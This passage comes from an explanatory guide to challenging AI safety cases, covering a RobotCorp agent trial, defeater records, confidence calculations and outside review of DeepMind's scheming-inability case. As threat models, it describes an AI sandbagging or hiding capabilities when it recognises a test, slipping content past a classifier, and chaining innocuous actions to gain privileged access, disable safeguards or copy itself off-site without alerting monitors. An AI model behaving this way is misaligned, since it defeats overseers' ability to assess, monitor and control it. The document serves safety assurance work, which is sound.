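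The trial also narrowed the decision. The team started by asking whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent, and ended by asking whether the head of product development should keep paying for the safety controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need. Barrett and colleagues count this as a success because nobody could have made the case for deployment, but a case for the less critical decision was feasible. A challenge session may also succeed by narrowing the decision.

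RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the agent, including any updates over the next three months, has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm in that period. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The authors divide the permitted risk among harm from human malice, from the agent's mistakes and from its scheming:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

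They then split scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm that the agent does directly to RobotCorp's own systems. They had not yet decided how to divide the risk between the two, but their claim about robot code already allows the full risk of 1 in 40,000. A challenger could object that this leaves nothing for direct harm. Both kinds of harm may be very unlikely, but the current figures don't adequately support the higher-level claim.

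It is hard to know how well the method would work in a real company. The same four people developed the case, looked for its flaws and stood in for the decision-maker, so the trial provides little evidence about how independent challengers would do. There was no real robot, and the evidence for the new controls is still "to be gathered". The team did not compare its method with another one. When members later compared the case with British guidance on human insiders, they noticed that they had not considered an AI influencing employees to do harm, which suggests that the brainstorm was not enough.

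### Testing the decision-maker

The trial's more unusual contribution is a set of tests for the decision-maker. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI tools can now produce polished safety documents that nobody really understands, so they ask the decision-maker for a Personal Understanding Statement, a short argument that they understand the matter well enough to decide. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reasons for facing this decision instead of an alternative. For each, the decision-maker must show that they can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise.

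The team devised more than thirty tests. In one, the decision-maker explains the system to a colleague without notes and then answers questions for 15 minutes. In another, an expert changes the system, for example by halving the number of people available to supervise the agent, and the decision-maker predicts which claims will weaken. In a third, the decision-maker looks for errors that an expert has planted in an analysis, without knowing how many there are.

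Nobody took the tests, so it is unknown whether they are practical or whether passing them leads to better decisions. Writing the statements did make team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case themselves. One entry records no understanding at all of where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from. This may be because the case contains no derivation of the figure, as the table of defeaters notes.

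The prediction test would be easy to adapt for a challenge session. Before the authors answer, the decision-maker privately writes down which claims will survive the scenario, then compares those predictions with the result. A wrong prediction would show which part of the case to study again before the formal review.

### Walking one scenario through the case

Barrett and colleagues raised a defeater against their own case: RobotCorp can withdraw the agent, but its code stays in the robots the company has already shipped. The defeater and their reply come from the trial. The scenario's details and the exchange around it are a reconstruction.

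The facilitator tells the story. Robots containing code from the agent have been working in customers' factories for six weeks. RobotCorp discovers that the agent has been scheming and suspends it the same afternoon. Engineers remove its work from all software still in development. Nine days later, a robot in a customer's factory moves outside its normal range while a worker is standing next to it.

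The group finds three claims that the story touches: that RobotCorp suspends the agent and removes its contributions once it has confirmed scheming, that physical safety mechanisms on the robot provide a backstop if the code is defective, and that harm from scheming through robot code stays below 1 in 40,000.

Next, the challengers say what would have to be true for the worker to be protected. The suspension does not affect robots that are already with customers, so something else has to prevent this accident. Either the physical mechanisms must work whatever the software does, or RobotCorp must be able to identify the affected robots and take them out of service within nine days.

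The authors reply that they never expected suspension to be enough. Checks before release limit how much harmful code gets into a robot, and the physical mechanisms limit how much of that code can hurt someone. After a confirmed discovery, RobotCorp also audits every shipped version containing the agent's work and, if the audit fails, recalls robots or repairs them in the field. The authors count whatever gets past these measures as residual risk.

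This is a reasonable plan, but the challengers asked for evidence. The drill planned as evidence for the suspension claim measures how fast RobotCorp can stop the agent and whether it catches all the code it should, but it doesn't cover a recall. The authors also have no test results for the physical mechanisms yet. The recorder therefore writes that the case has inadequate support for the claim about harm through robot code, because nobody has shown that an audit and recall would reach customers in time or that the physical mechanisms would protect people until then.

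The claim about suspension still stands, since RobotCorp did suspend the agent. RobotCorp also claims that agent-written code cannot override a physical limit. If a challenger produced a design document showing that the robot's software could do so, the recorder would write that this claim is false.

A challenger might also notice that the top-level claim concerns harm over the next three months, but its definitions count harm over the robots' whole lifetime. If the accident happened in month five, the authors could not tell from the wording alone whether it counted. This inconsistency would be a separate defeater, and rewriting the claim might be enough to answer it.

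In the trial, a decision-maker noted doubts about whether the audit and recall would work at scale. They judged that these doubts need not stop RobotCorp from funding more safety work, but would matter for deployment.

### Writing the defeater down

Someone who has to deal with the objection a month later needs more than a sentence in the minutes. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record based on 46 papers and their own experience with safety cases. The middle column of the table lists the record's fields, and the right-hand column fills them in for the shipped robots, with invented details where the trial has none.

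| Part of the card | Fields | Entry for the shipped robots |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag, type, version, date, status | RC-01; shipped code; logical; version 1; day of the session; open |
| What | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | Claim on harm through robot code; robots keep running the agent's code after its suspension; scenario in a challenge session |
| Why | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity | No evidence that recall would be fast enough; some harmful code passed the checks; possible death |
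| Who | People's expertise, automated tools | Robot safety engineer; no tools |
| When | Trigger, frequency, life-cycle phase | Discovery of scheming after shipping; each such discovery; operation |
| Where | Component, operating context | Robot control software; workplaces shared with people |
| How | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability and validity, limitations, residual risks | Audit and recall; untested; some customers may respond late; harmful code that the audit misses |
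| Comments | Notes | The authors' reply and the challengers' response |

Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". The trigger and context fields make such vague defeaters harder to write. The researchers also want records to preserve rebuttals and rejected arguments, so later reviewers can see why a team dismissed a concern. To protect privacy, the card lists contributors' professional backgrounds but not personal identifiers. In a company, this might also make it easier to criticise a manager's project, although colleagues will often guess who spoke.

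The card has 24 fields, too many to complete during the session. The recorder can fill in the affected claim, description, rationale, assumptions and trigger as the group talks. Whoever takes charge of the defeater can add the rest afterwards, especially mitigation, which the group is unlikely to settle in the session.

One of the paper's examples, about a drone that has to detect and avoid other aircraft, shows why the recorder should copy the claim exactly. The disputed claim is G1.2 in the paper's text but C3.2 on the finished card, where the wording is also slightly different. A reader can work out what the researchers meant, but in a safety case with hundreds of claims the same mistake could send someone to the wrong branch.

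The evidence for the cards is mainly two worked examples, the drone and a molecular circuit made of DNA, along with twelve further cards in a public collection. Gohar and colleagues have not yet studied how other people use them. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor objections and leaves out the serious ones to make a case look robust. A form can't prevent this, which is another reason not to have the case's authors act as recorder.

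### A half-day timetable

The timetable below is a reconstruction. No source tested it, and the durations are estimates.

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| In the week before | Authors freeze the case; challengers read it alone and list their doubts |
| 09:00–09:15 | Facilitator states the decision, the version, the system's boundaries and the period of validity |
| 09:15–09:30 | Recorder collects the lists of doubts, without discussion |
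| 09:30–10:15 | First scenario |
| 10:15–11:00 | Second scenario |
| 11:00–11:15 | Break |
| 11:15–12:00 | Third scenario |
| 12:00–12:20 | Group returns to the doubts that no scenario has touched |
| 12:20–12:50 | Recorder reads out the defeaters; the group corrects the wording and names a person to follow up each one |
| 12:50–13:00 | Decision-maker explains in his or her own words what is still unsupported |

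Each scenario gets 45 minutes: five to tell the story, five to find the claims, ten to say what would have to be true, fifteen for the authors' answers and ten to write the defeaters. If the authors need to look for a document, the recorder should log the point as open and the group should move on.

Individual preparation could include one of the RobotCorp tests, in which the decision-maker has 90 minutes to go through the system without automated help, using guide words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed". To pass, they must find at least two defeaters that an expert considers new and credible. Challengers could do the same exercise on the claims they know best. Nobody has taken the test, so 90 minutes may be too short or too long.

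Three scenarios will cover only a small part of a large case. The DeepMind review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly 78 working days in total. A half-day session with six people amounts to three working days, plus their reading. For a large case, the organiser would have to hold several sessions or limit a single session to the claims that worry the challengers most.

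## Weighing objections and deciding whether the case is ready

The RobotCorp walkthrough ended with an open card, RC-01, which records that nobody has shown a recall would reach customers before a shipped robot hurts someone. This defeater stays open until RobotCorp holds a practice recall. The authors can use the result to refute the defeater if the recall reaches every affected robot in time, but the result sustains it if, say, a third of the customers never answer.

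Bloomfield and colleagues have the investigator build a small argument under the defeater, with its own claims and evidence, which others can then attack. For example, a challenger might point out that RobotCorp warned its customers about the practice recall a week ahead, which would reopen RC-01.

Whether RC-01 is open or sustained, the claim about harm through robot code loses its support. So do the claim about scheming and the top-level claim above it, just as the doubt about monitoring undermined the cyber case. The recorder still has to keep the status on each card up to date, because someone must investigate an open defeater, while a sustained one requires the authors to revise the case and perhaps the system.

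When challengers prove that a lower claim is false, the claim above it becomes unsupported, which is weaker than false. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish the two for a logical reason. Even if a working recall would keep customers safe, a failed recall doesn't necessarily put them in danger, because something else might protect them. Assuming that it does is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent. A session that removes the support for the top-level claim therefore hasn't shown that the system is dangerous, but the developer still can't rely on the case.

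### What the authors can do about a defeater

If RC-01 stands, RobotCorp has five possible responses. The examples are invented.

- Change the system: engineers fit each robot with a speed limiter that works whatever the software does.
- Narrow the claim: the authors restrict the case to robots that operate behind fences, and the company restricts its sales to match.
- Gather evidence: RobotCorp repeats the practice recall without warning anyone.
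- Accept a residual doubt: the recall works well, but a few customers may respond a day late, and the decision-maker accepts that risk in writing.
- Withdraw the case: RobotCorp can't show that its customers would be safe, so it stops using the case to seek deployment.

Narrowing the claim is often the easiest fix because the authors just have to revise the written case. This helps only if the narrower claim still supports the one above it and the company keeps to the new limits. Changing the system takes more work and can make earlier evidence out of date. In either case, the challengers should test the revised argument against the same scenario before anyone closes the card.

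Bloomfield and colleagues keep resolved defeaters in the safety case as commentary. When the case's authors rewrite a claim, they should add a note explaining the original problem, because the old objection may not make sense beside the new wording.

### Which doubts a developer can accept

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, sort residual doubts by the risk they pose. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold for concern on its own, so developers have to treat it as a defeater and remove or reduce it. A minor doubt falls below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it, so ten might be acceptable even if a hundred are not. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even in large numbers. Only negligible doubts and a manageable number of minor ones should remain at the final assessment. In a later two-page summary, Bloomfield and Rushby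 set a stricter standard, which requires developers to eliminate all but the negligible risks.

At RobotCorp, one customer responding a day late might raise a minor doubt, but fifty could raise a significant one. This would be easy to miss if each case were on a separate card. The recorder should therefore group similar doubts and report a total for each group.

Developers can't accept every kind of doubt this way. If someone suspects a step in the reasoning is wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby want the team to investigate and eliminate the doubt, since the consequences could be serious. Barrett and colleagues suggest a separate category for doubts about conditions outside the developer's control, such as changes in the environment where people use the system.

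The weak point is deciding which level a doubt belongs to. Risk here means likelihood multiplied by severity, but Assurance 2.0 has no procedure for estimating either. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts do their best and document the result. Someone who wants to deploy the system has a reason to call a doubt minor, so it would be sensible for challengers to write down their own rating before they hear the case authors' rating.

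### How a scenario can weaken a test result

Some scenarios leave the evidence intact but make it count for less. Let C be the claim that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and E the result that it failed a test of the relevant skills. The result supports the claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

P(E|C) / P(E|not C).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby include the logarithm of this ratio among their measures of evidence and trace that measure to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

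Suppose a model without the skill fails the test 90% of the time, since graders sometimes pass one by mistake, and a model with the skill fails 60% of the time, because the test is poor at drawing the skill out. A failure is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the model lacks the skill. A challenger describes a scenario in which the model recognises the test and conceals what it can do. The group finds this plausible and raises the 60% estimate to 80%, so the ratio falls to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13. Someone who started with even odds that the model lacks the skill would have moved to 60% after a failure under the first estimate, but only to 53% under the revised one. At a ratio of 1, the test would provide no evidence.

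The model failed the test either way, so the authors can keep the claim that records its score. They have to repair the inference from that score to the conclusion that the model lacks the ability. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend separate claims for what a team measured and what the measurement means, which makes this kind of flaw easier to find.

Running the same test again would add little, since a model that concealed its skill once could do so again. New evidence adds most when the team would be unlikely to see it if the claim were false. The team could first train the model to do its best on similar tasks, then run a new test. If 90% of incapable models would fail that test but only 30% of capable ones would, failure would be three times as likely for an incapable model, giving a likelihood ratio of 3.

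The scenario is a reason for the group to raise the bottom figure, but it doesn't establish how far to raise it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept informal use of such measures. In a session, it may be enough to ask, "How likely were we to see this result anyway?"

### Confidence in the whole argument

The earlier calculation for the seven-day shutdown gave 0.43, but it treated every side-claim as certain. Barrett and colleagues' fragment has seven uncertain components: the three lower claims, a side-claim for the evidence under each, and the side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay. With their illustrative values for all seven, the product is

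0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

The doubts add up to 1.5, so the more cautious method gives a lower bound of zero. The same two methods produce the 99.3% that each component needs for 95% overall:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

1 − (7 × 0.007) ≈ 0.95.

Both calculations assume that the top-level claim needs all seven components. If either of two independent arguments were enough on its own, 90% confidence in each would give 99% confidence in the claim (1 − 0.1 × 0.1). A developer with two truly independent safeguards may therefore be in a better position than the 99.3% figure suggests.

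The product also assumes that the components succeed or fail independently. Barrett and colleagues doubt this holds in their example, because the same team and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. If the components tend to succeed or fail together, the true figure can be higher than the product. If they always fail together, 95% for each gives 95% overall. The lower bound from adding up the doubts holds either way, because the chance that at least one component fails is never greater than the sum of the separate chances.

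Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when people state their confidence in one claim, they often already assume that the rest of the case is true. Multiplying these confidence levels is then legitimate even if the claims are not independent. A facilitator who wants these numbers should therefore ask, "If everything else here holds, how sure are you of this?"

The methods also penalise thoroughness, because each uncertain claim added to a case lowers its overall confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a four-level argument with four inputs to each step, where 99% confidence in every component at the bottom yields less than 8% at the top. They think such figures are far too low, since similar calculations would give little confidence in modern aircraft, which have a good safety record. They let analysts adjust the result by hand to credit a well-justified argument, but this makes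 the result depend even more on the analyst's judgement.

### Asking language models for the probabilities

One established way to estimate the probabilities is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, because they had no panel of human experts. They assigned the instances 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds per question.

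The panel's first test used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known answers and dating from after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters on this set, even though the forecasters could use more recent information. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time.

Barrett and colleagues used language models to estimate the probability that eight existing defeaters to the cyber case would stand, though the models can also write defeaters. They repeated the estimates ten times, and the last column shows the standard deviation across those runs in percentage points.

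| Defeater | Estimate | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have an incentive not to shut the model down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators under pressure bias the tasks | 66% | 4 |
| Developers can't see all the ways people enhance the model | 62% | 7 |
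| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

Barrett and colleagues expect that more work on the case would deal with most of these defeaters. They regard the small variation as a strength because outsiders can reproduce the estimates. Reproducibility is an advantage over asking one expert once, but it is little evidence of accuracy. The 50 "experts" share the same training data and can repeat its errors, so their estimates can be consistently wrong.

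The procedure also favours agreement. It stops once the estimates are close together, and it gives more weight to instances that keep giving the same answer. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Disagreement may therefore be a useful warning, but the panel can still be wrong when its members agree.

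The benchmark is also only a partial guide to the defeaters. On Metaculus, someone eventually checks whether an event happened by a given date, but nobody can check a statement such as "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" without first deciding how much bias counts. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the answers are yes, someone who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated. Seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%, and many of the gaps between estimates are no larger than the variation between runs, so the estimates hardly help a team choose among those seven defeaters.

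The low figure for scheming needs particular caution because the model's training data ended in October 2023, so its estimate is unlikely to reflect what researchers have learned since. A newer model would be trained on more recent research, but its instances would still make the same mistakes as one another. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to keep doing this work for now, perhaps with help from models.

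### Which defeater to investigate first

A session may produce more defeaters than the team can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues start with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the widest changes to the system or the case. This avoids spending a month on evidence for a branch that the authors later delete. For the remaining defeaters, they calculate a score:

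score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort).

Probability is the chance that the defeater will stand. Impact is the gain in confidence at the top of the tree if the team refutes the defeater. Each team chooses its own weights, w₁ to w₃. The following comparison of two defeaters from the cyber case uses illustrative inputs and sets all the weights to 1.

| | Monitoring misses attacks | Managers resist a shutdown |
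|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The team would investigate monitoring first. That seems reasonable, but the impact values are so small that they hardly affect the result. An invented third defeater with a probability of 0.3, an impact of 0.4 and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.17 and come second. If the team raises the weight on impact to 5, the third defeater scores 3.83 and overtakes monitoring, which scores 1.92. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

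The formula has other problems. Barrett and colleagues include a weight on effort because a team with few resources may care more about effort, but this weight divides every score by the same number, so it cannot change their order. A defeater's score also rises with both its likelihood of standing and the confidence the team would gain by refuting it, although a defeater that is likely to stand is unlikely to bring that gain. The formula also omits severity, so a defeater that could lead to a death gets no priority over one that could lead to a small financial loss.

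In a session, the group could still use the three inputs as questions by asking which defeaters would overturn the argument, which could lead to the worst harm, and which someone could settle within a few days. Quick checks that might defeat the whole case should come before long work on details.

### Whether to report the numbers

Many practitioners would leave the probabilities out. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with such cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone can reliably turn a qualitative judgement about evidence into a single number. Barrett and colleagues also cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who found that some proposed techniques give implausible results and that the inventors usually illustrated their techniques with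 examples instead of testing them. Some reviewers of AI safety cases have declined to publish point estimates.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method should avoid these problems because they apply it only to arguments already judged sound, and because it errs on the side of caution. Barrett and colleagues think further work should check this claim. Even a cautious method can produce a lower bound that is too high if it starts from overconfident estimates.

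Numerical estimates can still be useful. "Fairly confident" can hide a disagreement between someone who means 70% and someone who means 99%. If the group writes down both figures, it can ask why they differ, and the reasons may lead to a new defeater. Barrett and colleagues found that working out estimates can improve a case even when the estimates are hard to defend.

The sceptics have the better argument about the final figure. Stating that the case is "95% certain" would imply more precision than the estimates support and could distract the decision-maker from a single unsupported claim. It seems best to keep the estimates in the working notes, with a range and the reasons, and use them to compare versions of the argument. The formal reviewers should receive the defeaters, with the status of each and the evidence. If the authors report an overall probability, they should also state the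 assumptions and show how changing the estimates affects it.

### When to send the case to review

Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument complete when its parts form a connected tree and every branch ends in evidence, an assumption, an accepted residual risk or a reference to another completed case. No unrefuted defeaters may remain except those the developer has identified as residual risks. For a challenge session, this suggests the following criteria, of which the last three are a reconstruction:

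- Every branch of the tree is complete.
- The team has refuted every defeater, overcome it by changing the case or the system, or accepted it as a residual doubt.
- The decision-maker has accepted the residual doubts individually and as a total.
- The challengers have repeated the relevant scenarios on every part that changed.
- The top-level claim still matches the decision.

A case that nobody has challenged could meet most of these criteria, because it would have no defeaters. The recorder's list of the claims the group examined should therefore go to the reviewers with the case.

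As a last check, the decision-maker can draft what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement. They designed it for assessors of a finished case to give their verdict and explain why they trust their own judgement. It covers the assessors' understanding of the system, the doubts they explored and the evidence that could prove the claim wrong. If the decision-maker can't name any such evidence, they aren't ready to defend the case.

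Strict criteria give a team under pressure a reason to relabel an awkward defeater as a minor doubt. If a deadline forces the case into review early, the authors should leave the defeater open and mark the top-level claim as unsupported. The reviewers can then send the case back or consider whether the evidence is good enough for a less critical decision.

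## Weaknesses that scenarios expose in AI safety cases

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Newer models have since surpassed Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the argument is still worth studying because outside reviewers critiqued it in detail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes what they found.

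### The argument and its reviewers

DeepMind's argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is knowledge of what one is and of the setting one works in. DeepMind supports this branch with published research and its own threat modelling.
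- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth or lacks the awareness. DeepMind supports this branch with tests on proxy tasks.

If severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that both are required. If either ability were enough, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both. If some route to severe harm required neither, DeepMind would learn nothing about that route from its tests. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities.

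The six reviewers spent roughly four person-months on the case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Because this was a long review rather than a challenge session, it shows what a skilled team can find in a safety case but not how much a group would find in half a day.

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and credit DeepMind with already noting ten of them, so DeepMind was better at spotting flaws in its own case than the worry about motivated reasoning might suggest. However, it left those ten unresolved. It called them important but still expected the case to hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

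Some of the criticism reflects the standard the reviewers chose. They judged the case as support for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, also helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method they applied, and a few objections concern the format that the method requires. For example, they object that DeepMind attaches evidence to claims without an argument in between. The more serious weaknesses do not depend on the format. The reviewers did not record which technique produced which finding, but readers can usually infer from the order of the work whether a finding came from a scenario or a close reading.

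### Undefined harm, unclear scope and no system model

The reviewers found by close reading alone that DeepMind had not defined severe harm. Another DeepMind paper describes it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a more definite threshold, so they consulted New York's RAISE Act and a British government risk scale. They then defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

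The reviewers also compared the wording in different parts of DeepMind's paper. In the diagram of the argument, the top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text mostly discusses severe harm through scheming, and the abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood the broad claim to be deliberate. DeepMind assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, so the argument depends on that oversight.

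Comparing the case with DeepMind's safety framework revealed another gap. The framework treats misuse, AI research and misalignment as separate categories of risk, so it is unclear which would cover the harm if an employee misused a model that was also scheming.

The reviewers also noticed on a close reading that the description of the system was missing, but they had to model the system themselves to see why this mattered. A language model that knows little about its surroundings can learn about them from its instructions, retrieved documents and memory of earlier sessions, so the deployed system may have more situational awareness than the bare model showed in a test.

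Some of these gaps may exist only in the published version. The reviewers acknowledge that DeepMind may have had hazard analyses or a system model that it did not release. Challengers inside the company could ask for them, and their objection would be much stronger if nobody could produce them.

### Routes to harm that need less stealth

DeepMind considered three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. On a close reading, the reviewers found this list a useful start. They saw no structured record of causes and consequences and no argument that the list was complete, but they needed scenarios to find out what was missing.

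In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding agent work on systems close to live services. The agent changes some settings, such as how the service routes traffic, and submits the change with a plausible summary. The change passes the automated checks and a reviewer approves it. Later, an ordinary variation in demand triggers a chain of failures across Google Cloud that disrupts payment processors, airlines and hospitals. In another scenario, a security engineer in a hurry gives an AI tool broad access to fix a vulnerability. The patch passes its tests but introduces a subtle new weakness, which outside attackers exploit on a large scale.

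The coding agent only needs to be able to write and modify code, while the security tool also needs some cybersecurity skill. As in the sandbox story, stealth and situational awareness would help but are not necessary. These accidents could therefore happen even if DeepMind's test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are entirely correct.

DeepMind could reply that an accident is not scheming. That reply would defend a claim about scheming but not the broad claim in the diagram, so DeepMind would have to narrow the top-level claim or add arguments that cover accidents.

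A different pathway is harder to dismiss in this way because the model is misaligned and acts on purpose. It gradually learns about its surroundings during normal work, then combines actions that look harmless individually, such as reading a file or changing a setting, until it has privileged access. It might then disable a safety classifier or copy itself to a server outside the company. No single action alerts the monitors, so the model needs less skill at concealment than it would need to hide one obviously harmful act. If this pathway is realistic, DeepMind set its threshold for stealth too high.

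The reviewers did not test whether the scenario is realistic. They rated the chance that a model would disable safeguards as medium to high and the chance that it would help produce a bioweapon as low, but did not run a chain of actions past a real monitor. A monitor that examines whole sequences of actions might catch harm that one examining single actions would miss. In a session, the challengers could ask which kind DeepMind uses and whether anybody has tested it on a harmful sequence of individually harmless steps.

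### What DeepMind's tests measured

The reviewers' criticism of the tests came mainly from reading the individual tasks closely. They found two of DeepMind's five stealth tests informative. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other, it has to word prohibited content so that a classifier misses it. A model could fail a third test, a long strategic task, simply because it plans badly. Results on the remaining two could reflect persuasion, speed or weak oversight as much as stealth.

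Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness require the model to notice that it cannot finish a task without modifying a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Most of the tasks take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over several. A model might also fail because it gives up too early or uses its tools poorly, even if it understands its situation.

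Using the idea behind likelihood ratios, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show the measured behaviour on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. The scenarios help explain the difference because they include memory, tools and chains of actions that most of the tests leave out.

The reviewers developed these points into the first of three counter-cases, in which they argue that the test results do not justify DeepMind's conclusion. It has six parts, and they consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough:

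- The model may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability.
- The awareness tests cover too little.
- The stealth tests provide less evidence than their number suggests.
- Tests of a model's outward behaviour cannot provide the assurance that a system capable of severe harm requires.
- The awareness tests measure what the model does, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and does not act on it.
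- DeepMind does not argue that behavioural tests are an adequate kind of evidence for its conclusion.

The point about sandbagging is especially hard for DeepMind to answer. It would be circular to reply that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not understand its situation well enough to underperform on purpose, because the tests are supposed to establish exactly that. DeepMind had listed sandbagging as a limitation of its evidence but, according to the reviewers, took no measures to rule it out.

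The objection to behavioural testing in general is more open to dispute. The reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. To demonstrate this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a team would need about three billion independent trials without a failure:

(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3 × 10⁹.

No developer could do this for a language model, and few trials would resemble real deployment. By this standard, every inability argument that relies mainly on tests would fail. That may be right for a system with access to critical infrastructure, but it seems too strict for a research paper or a tightly limited trial. The objections to the individual tests are more useful to the authors, who could answer them by testing the whole agent over several sessions and adding tasks that do not involve configuration files.

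### Human oversight and two software failures

DeepMind's threshold for stealth rests on a comparison with human employees. The diagram includes the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, citing "threat modelling and examples" as evidence. The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. DeepMind infers that an AI under similar oversight would need top human-level stealth to cause such harm.

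To challenge this, the reviewers looked for cases in which people caused great harm under ordinary oversight. They chose two software failures:

- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems. The reviewers cite estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

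The staff at both companies had access to a powerful system, and nobody had to hide anything for a bad change to get past the usual controls.

The CrowdStrike outage caused more damage than the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so it directly contradicts the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The Knight Capital incident is a weaker example. It shows how quickly an ordinary change can do damage, but its losses fell well short of the threshold and do not count as severe harm under the reviewers' definition.

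The CrowdStrike outage removes the support for the claim that an AI would need top human-level stealth, but doesn't prove the claim false. A defender could restore the support by narrowing the claim about humans to deliberate harm. The narrower claim would be that people who want to cause severe harm cannot do so under default oversight unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it. Neither failure contradicts this version, because both were accidents. A saboteur has to choose a change that will do enormous damage and also get it approved, whereas CrowdStrike's staff released one without realizing it was harmful.

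The narrower claim still needs evidence, and the CrowdStrike outage remains relevant because it shows that a change can look routine, pass the controls and cause severe harm. A saboteur who submitted a similar change could call it a mistake if anyone noticed, which requires some deception but perhaps not top human-level stealth. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost billions of euros in 2008 on a trader's positions. That case is closer to the narrower claim because the trader concealed the positions, although he did not set out to harm the bank. The reviewers state that none of the three cases involved top human-level covert behaviour, but they give no details of how the trader hid his positions.

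DeepMind could make the claim easier to test by naming the controls it relies on. An invented version might read: "Used by the listed teams, the model could not deliberately cause more than $1 billion in damage, because two people approve every change and each change reaches 1% of machines before the rest." The challengers could then test this version against the CrowdStrike outage. The gradual release would probably catch an update that crashes machines immediately. The challengers could then suppose that the harmful code stays dormant for a month, until it is on every machine. DeepMind would have to show that the two approvers would recognise such code, or concede that the gradual release does not protect against it.

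The comparison with employees also has problems that do not depend on past accidents. The second counter-case describes how AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can review, and can share the same flaw across many copies. Reviewers get tired and may come to trust a system that is usually right. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. DeepMind had already listed several of these differences as defeaters, so this part of the counter-case mostly builds on doubts that DeepMind had raised but not resolved.

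### The organisation and the expiry date

The third counter-case is that evidence about the product is not enough without evidence about the company that runs it. The reviewers reached this objection by comparing the case with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so it came from reading with specialist knowledge more than from a scenario. They describe four ways in which the missing evidence could undermine the case:

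- The company updates the model, and the old test results no longer apply to the version in use.
- A flaw in the testing software distorts the results, or the model tampers with it.
- Commercial pressure leads managers to weaken oversight, and nobody has the authority to stop them.
- Staff lack the skills to judge safety evidence or are afraid to report problems.

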